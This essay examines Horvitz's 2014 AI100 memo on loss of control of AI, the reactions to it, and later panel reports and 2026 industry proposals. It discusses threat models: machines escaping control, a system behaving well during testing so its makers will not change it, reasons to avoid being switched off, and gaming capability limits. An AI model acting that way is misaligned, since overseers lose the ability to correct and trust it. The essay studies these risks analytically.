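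The panel also found that the public had little say in how AI was developed and used. Horvitz wanted experts to learn what people understood and to inform them better, but he asked about the public's preferences only in the entry on privacy. Some Americans have since expressed theirs indirectly. Constantin reported that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the week before the panel's report came out.

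The memo's omission of fabricated images and recordings is easier to excuse, because few people could have foreseen their effects at the time. The panel concluded that such fabrications had ended a century-old assumption that photographs and recordings are trustworthy evidence. But Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, the method behind many early computer-generated faces, only in June 2014, the month Stanford accepted Horvitz's proposal.

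Algorithmic discrimination is a more serious omission, because researchers had already described it. Friedman and Nissenbaum analysed the problem in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). Sweeney found in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013) that searches for names common among black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Horvitz used the word "biases" only for the weaknesses of human thinking, which he hoped machines would help correct. Discrimination could fit under ethics or law, but those entries do not mention it.

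A longer list would have fixed this gap but not the general difficulty. Horvitz asked what might surprise us technically, which covers scaling, fake videos and everything else he missed. That will still be a fair question in 2114, but it gives a panel no guidance on where to look. His question about the telephone was narrow enough for legislators to answer, and in much of the world it may soon be of only historical interest. A study meant to last a century also needs narrow questions, and someone has to keep replacing them. The committee began replacing them with its 2019 workshop on predicting human behaviour, a use of AI in which discrimination is an obvious danger.

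## Loss of control of AI systems: the memo's entry, the reactions and the later reports

Loss of control has the longest of the memo's eighteen entries. Horvitz noted that people had worried about it for more than a hundred years. He gave no examples, but the novelist Samuel Butler warned in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 that machines would come to rule over people.

Horvitz described two ways a superintelligence might escape human control, through a "slow, insidious course of refinement" or through a fast climb to a singularity. Slow improvement would leave time to respond, but only if somebody noticed the danger while each new system looked much like the last. For a fast climb, the safeguards would have to be ready beforehand.

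The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a way to compare the two routes in his book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. He divided the effort that goes into improving a system by the difficulty of improving it further, which he called recalcitrance. The result is the rate at which the system's intelligence, *I*, grows. Suppose the system does most of the work itself, so that the effort is proportional to *I*. If the difficulty stays constant, *I* grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises in proportion to *I*, *I* grows at a constant rate. If the difficulty falls in proportion to 1/*I*, the growth rate is *kI*² for some constant *k*, and starting from *I*₀ the formula reaches infinity at time 1/(*kI*₀). No real machine could do that, but the formula shows that an intelligence explosion depends largely on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

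Horvitz asked whether such "dystopic outcomes" were possible, how they might come about, what people could do in advance to make them less likely, and what research would help. He argued that they were worth studying even if the fears were unwarranted, because researchers might find that the outcomes were infeasible or learn how to make them less likely. In either case, people would have less to worry about.

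This leaves out some possible results. A study could be inconclusive, or it could find that the risk is real and that nobody knows how to lower it, in which case people ought to worry more. It is also very hard to show that loss of control is infeasible, because one would have to rule out every way it could happen, including those that depend on machines nobody has thought of yet. Horvitz's case for study is better without the promise of reassurance, since research on loss of control is worth doing if it could change what people build.

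### Specifying safe behaviour and asking for help

Horvitz covered much of the technical work on control in a separate entry on safety and autonomy. He wanted better ways to specify what an autonomous system should do and to verify that it does so, even in situations its designers did not foresee. He suggested theorem proving, decision theory and program verification as tools, and expected progress to be relevant to loss of control as well.

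The 2009 panel had reviewed methods that Horvitz compared to formal versions of Asimov's Laws, the rules in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid robots from harming people. An early example is Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), which proposed that designers mark some conditions that planning software must never disturb and others that it must restore when it finishes.

That approach works only if someone can write the conditions down. Developers mostly train modern AI systems instead of programming them, and the reward used in training usually captures only part of what they want. Training also cannot cover every situation the system will meet. Verification is of limited help, because a system can fully satisfy an incomplete specification and still do harm.

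Horvitz also asked whether systems could recognise when they did not know enough to act, and turn to people for help. Under decision theory, a system should ask rather than act whenever (1 − *p*)*h* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the action is right, *h* is the harm if it is wrong, and *c* is the harm done by interrupting someone who knows the answer. A system that is 99 percent sure should still ask if a mistake would do more than a hundred times as much harm as the interruption.

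The rule fails if the system is overconfident or has the wrong idea of harm, because it then won't recognize that it should ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a related problem. In the model, a machine that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off, because it can learn about its goal from the person's decision. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain, and a machine that is certain of a mistaken goal has no such reason.

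Both of Horvitz's entries now describe recognised fields of research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment, specification and verification as separate areas. Most of this research has developed outside AI100, which mainly produces reports.

### Fear as a problem in itself

Horvitz was also concerned about the fear of AI. In the entry on psychology, he asked where anxieties about machines had come from over the centuries and how films and stories fed them. In the entry on outreach, he asked whether anxiety about loss of control, which some considered "premature or erroneous", might slow or shut down research that would benefit humankind.

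He believed people were already dying because of delays in medicine, so his question was reasonable. But warnings had rarely reduced funding for AI. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, mainly because AI had disappointed people. The warnings since 2014 have not kept money away either. The third Study Panel found that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms, and that the chipmaker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15 percent of US stock market gains in 2025, as Constantin reported.

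The memo is also somewhat one-sided about psychology. Horvitz proposed research into why people fear superintelligence, but not into why others are confident that it will cause no trouble. AI researchers have professional and financial reasons to be confident, just as film-makers have reasons to frighten people. He asked about "the multiple risks of poor understanding", which could include unwarranted confidence, but his only example was unwarranted fear.

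### Horvitz and the warnings of 2014

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A capable machine might also behave well during testing because it understood that its makers would otherwise change it. Good test results would then be poor evidence of safety. Bostrom used the term "control problem" for the task of keeping such a machine from doing harm.

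Other warnings that year were blunter. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told students in October that developing AI was "summoning the demon". In December, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete with machines that redesigned themselves. The inventor Clive Sinclair thought AI would inevitably wipe out humanity.

The BBC set these remarks beside Horvitz's own in *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*, its report on a video he made in January 2015 after winning an AAAI prize. He said of losing control of some kinds of intelligence, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said the same month that he was concerned about superintelligence, and HuffPost reported the contrast under the headline *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat*.

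Horvitz did not expect people to lose control of AI systems, but his confidence rested on their being "very proactive" about how they put those systems into use. This explains why he would still pay for a study of the risk.

He also told the BBC that AI would be the next, and perhaps the last, enduring battlefield among the major IT companies. His laboratory was already putting more than a quarter of its attention and resources into AI. He welcomed the competition because it would speed up research. But competition also makes his first prediction harder to believe, because a company that stops to check its systems risks falling behind its rivals.

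Horvitz gave a technical reason for his doubts later in 2015, in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, which he wrote with Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president. They thought an unlimited intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists knew about computational complexity, the study of how much computing different problems require. Many problems become enormously harder as they grow, so doubling a machine's capability might make the next improvement much more than twice as hard, which would be a steep rise in what Bostrom called recalcitrance.

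This is a good argument against unlimited growth, but a much weaker one against machines far surpassing people, because human brains face the same limits and nobody has shown that brains are close to them. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that self-improvement might still produce large jumps in ability. They also described a more ordinary risk, that a machine might obey instructions too literally. For example, a self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles per hour and endanger pedestrians.

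Horvitz was closer to the people giving the warnings than the headlines suggested. In January 2015 he, Hawking and Musk signed an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. They agreed that scientists should work on preventing a catastrophe, though they disagreed about how likely one was.

He was less willing to slow down. When another open letter called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, he told *Fortune* that he would prefer more knowledge and even faster research. AAAI (2025) published a survey with the report of a new presidential panel, on which Horvitz served. About 70 percent of respondents also opposed halting research on human-level AI until people could fully control it. Some of them may still have been worried, since full control is a demanding condition. In *Now, Later,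 and Lasting* (2024), Horvitz and his co-authors wrote that the field was increasingly divided between short-term and long-term concerns, and that both were critically important.

### One topic among eighteen, or the most important one

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, focused its research on the control problem. In the *January 2015 Newsletter*, its director, Muehlhauser (2015), told supporters that two of Horvitz's eighteen topics amounted to that problem. He did not name them, but one must have been loss of control and the other was almost certainly safety and autonomy. He added that there was "no word yet" on how soon anyone funded through the programme would study the open questions.

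That was polite, but it pointed to a real limitation. AI100 pays for panels that assess the state of knowledge, but there is little sign it ever paid for technical research on control. Funding for that work came from elsewhere, such as the $10 million Musk gave the Future of Life Institute for safety research in the same month. MIRI had just raised $200,000 in its winter campaign, so even modest grants from Stanford would have made a difference to the field.

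People who think loss of control matters more than the other topics usually begin by arguing that it could be permanent. Legislators can repeal a bad privacy law, and a later Study Panel can explain what went wrong, but if people cannot stop or correct a machine, there might be nobody able to do either. In most of his other questions, including those about the distribution of work and the conduct of war, Horvitz also assumes that people will still be making the decisions. And if the technical work takes decades, researchers have to begin before the danger is obvious.

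One reason to treat loss of control as one topic among many is that other dangers are serious too. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants see the group's answers and can revise their own. They gave 18 of 24 areas of risk at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current trends continue. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent. The risks surely overlap, so the chance implied by the answers is lower, but the experts still did not see only one serious danger. The weakness of this evidence is that "catastrophic" covers a wide range of outcomes, including some from which people can recover, such as a cyberattack that cripples a country.

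Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a deeper objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species with its own plans. In their view, a machine's abilities give it power only when people and institutions put it to use, and institutions change slowly enough to keep control. They also warned that policies designed for superintelligence could backfire. Restricting AI to a few trusted companies, for instance, would concentrate power and leave society less resilient.

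The essay is persuasive about hospitals and courts, where rules and habits slow the adoption of AI. It is less persuasive about software companies, which can adopt a new model within days and use it to build the next one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI could become dangerous inside the companies that develop it, before the rest of society has decided how to use it.

A political objection has become more common since the companies' leaders began to give warnings like Hawking's. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. She may be right about who benefits, but executives can have selfish reasons for describing a real danger, so their motives are weak evidence about the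 risk.

Loss of control of AI systems could be permanent, which seems a good reason for AI100 to cover it in every report. The panels have room to keep covering the other topics too.

### What the three reports concluded

The first Study Panel dealt with the subject briefly in 2016. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" because, it said, nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to do so in the near future. The panel also shared Horvitz's worry about anxiety. It wrote that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, this could slow the technology or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making it safe.

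The panel's finding covered only imminent threats, whereas Horvitz had asked whether loss of control was possible at all, and by what route. The panel was looking ahead only to 2030, and its reassurance was sensible for that period. Its reason, that no machine had self-sustaining long-term goals, has become weaker. AI agents now carry out some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. People set those tasks and the agents stop when the work is done, so they still lack self-sustaining goals, but they are closer to having them than earlier systems were.

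The second panel was still reassuring in 2021. According to the World Economic Forum (2021), it considered worries about superintelligent machines and mass job losses premature, because both would require AI far more capable than any then available. Its main concern was incompetent machines. Axios' *When AI breaks bad* (2021) also identified AI that does not work as intended as the larger concern. The panel listed the most pressing dangers as people treating AI as a cure-all, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine.

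Those dangers were real and deserved the space. Calling the worry about loss of control premature was riskier, because it depended on a forecast of how fast AI would improve. OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months later, and scaling then improved AI more than the field's insiders had expected. A panel that cannot predict AI's capabilities five years ahead is poorly placed to judge that it is too early to prepare for them.

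The third panel took a different tone. In one of the takeaways that Smith listed, it wrote that risks once seen as pure science fiction were emerging and that existing ethical concerns needed "ever more attention". Like Horvitz in 2014, it did not choose between present and future dangers. In the takeaway on cybersecurity, the panel distinguished between people abusing AI and powerful AI systems themselves causing harm. The second is closer to loss of control, although an AI system can cause harm while still under human control.

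The title of a *Financial Times* article published about a week after the report, *The Dangers of AI 'Handoverism'*, suggests another way of losing control. According to a summary by Stanford HAI, the article relays the report authors' argument that using AI is a collective choice, not a technological inevitability. People might hand decisions to machines one at a time, because each handover is convenient, until they can no longer easily take them back. This could happen without a superintelligence or a machine with bad intentions. Horvitz's slow scenario was about machines improving gradually, and he did not consider that people might gradually give up control to machines that were simply useful.

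None of the three panels' main findings answers the memo's questions. The first two were about timing, and the third was that some risks had begun to appear. They do not cover how people might lose control, how likely each route is, or which research would help most. One reason is that none of the twelve standing questions AI100 gives its panels is about control, though they do cover the most pressing dangers of AI and the prospects for more general AI. A panel can therefore answer all of them without discussing control, or mention it only as one danger in a list.

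### The companies on human control in 2026

In 2014, the best-known warnings came from people who did not build AI for a living. ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the industry's most powerful executives were issuing such warnings and calling for slower development. One of them, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

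In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Horvitz had counted on this kind of proactive care, but the delay may have little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

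On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

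A shared limit would address the competition Horvitz had described in 2015, because a careful company would no longer fall behind its rivals. But the companies would need a measure they could all trust. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers could make a model more capable through further training by trial and error while keeping it within such a limit.
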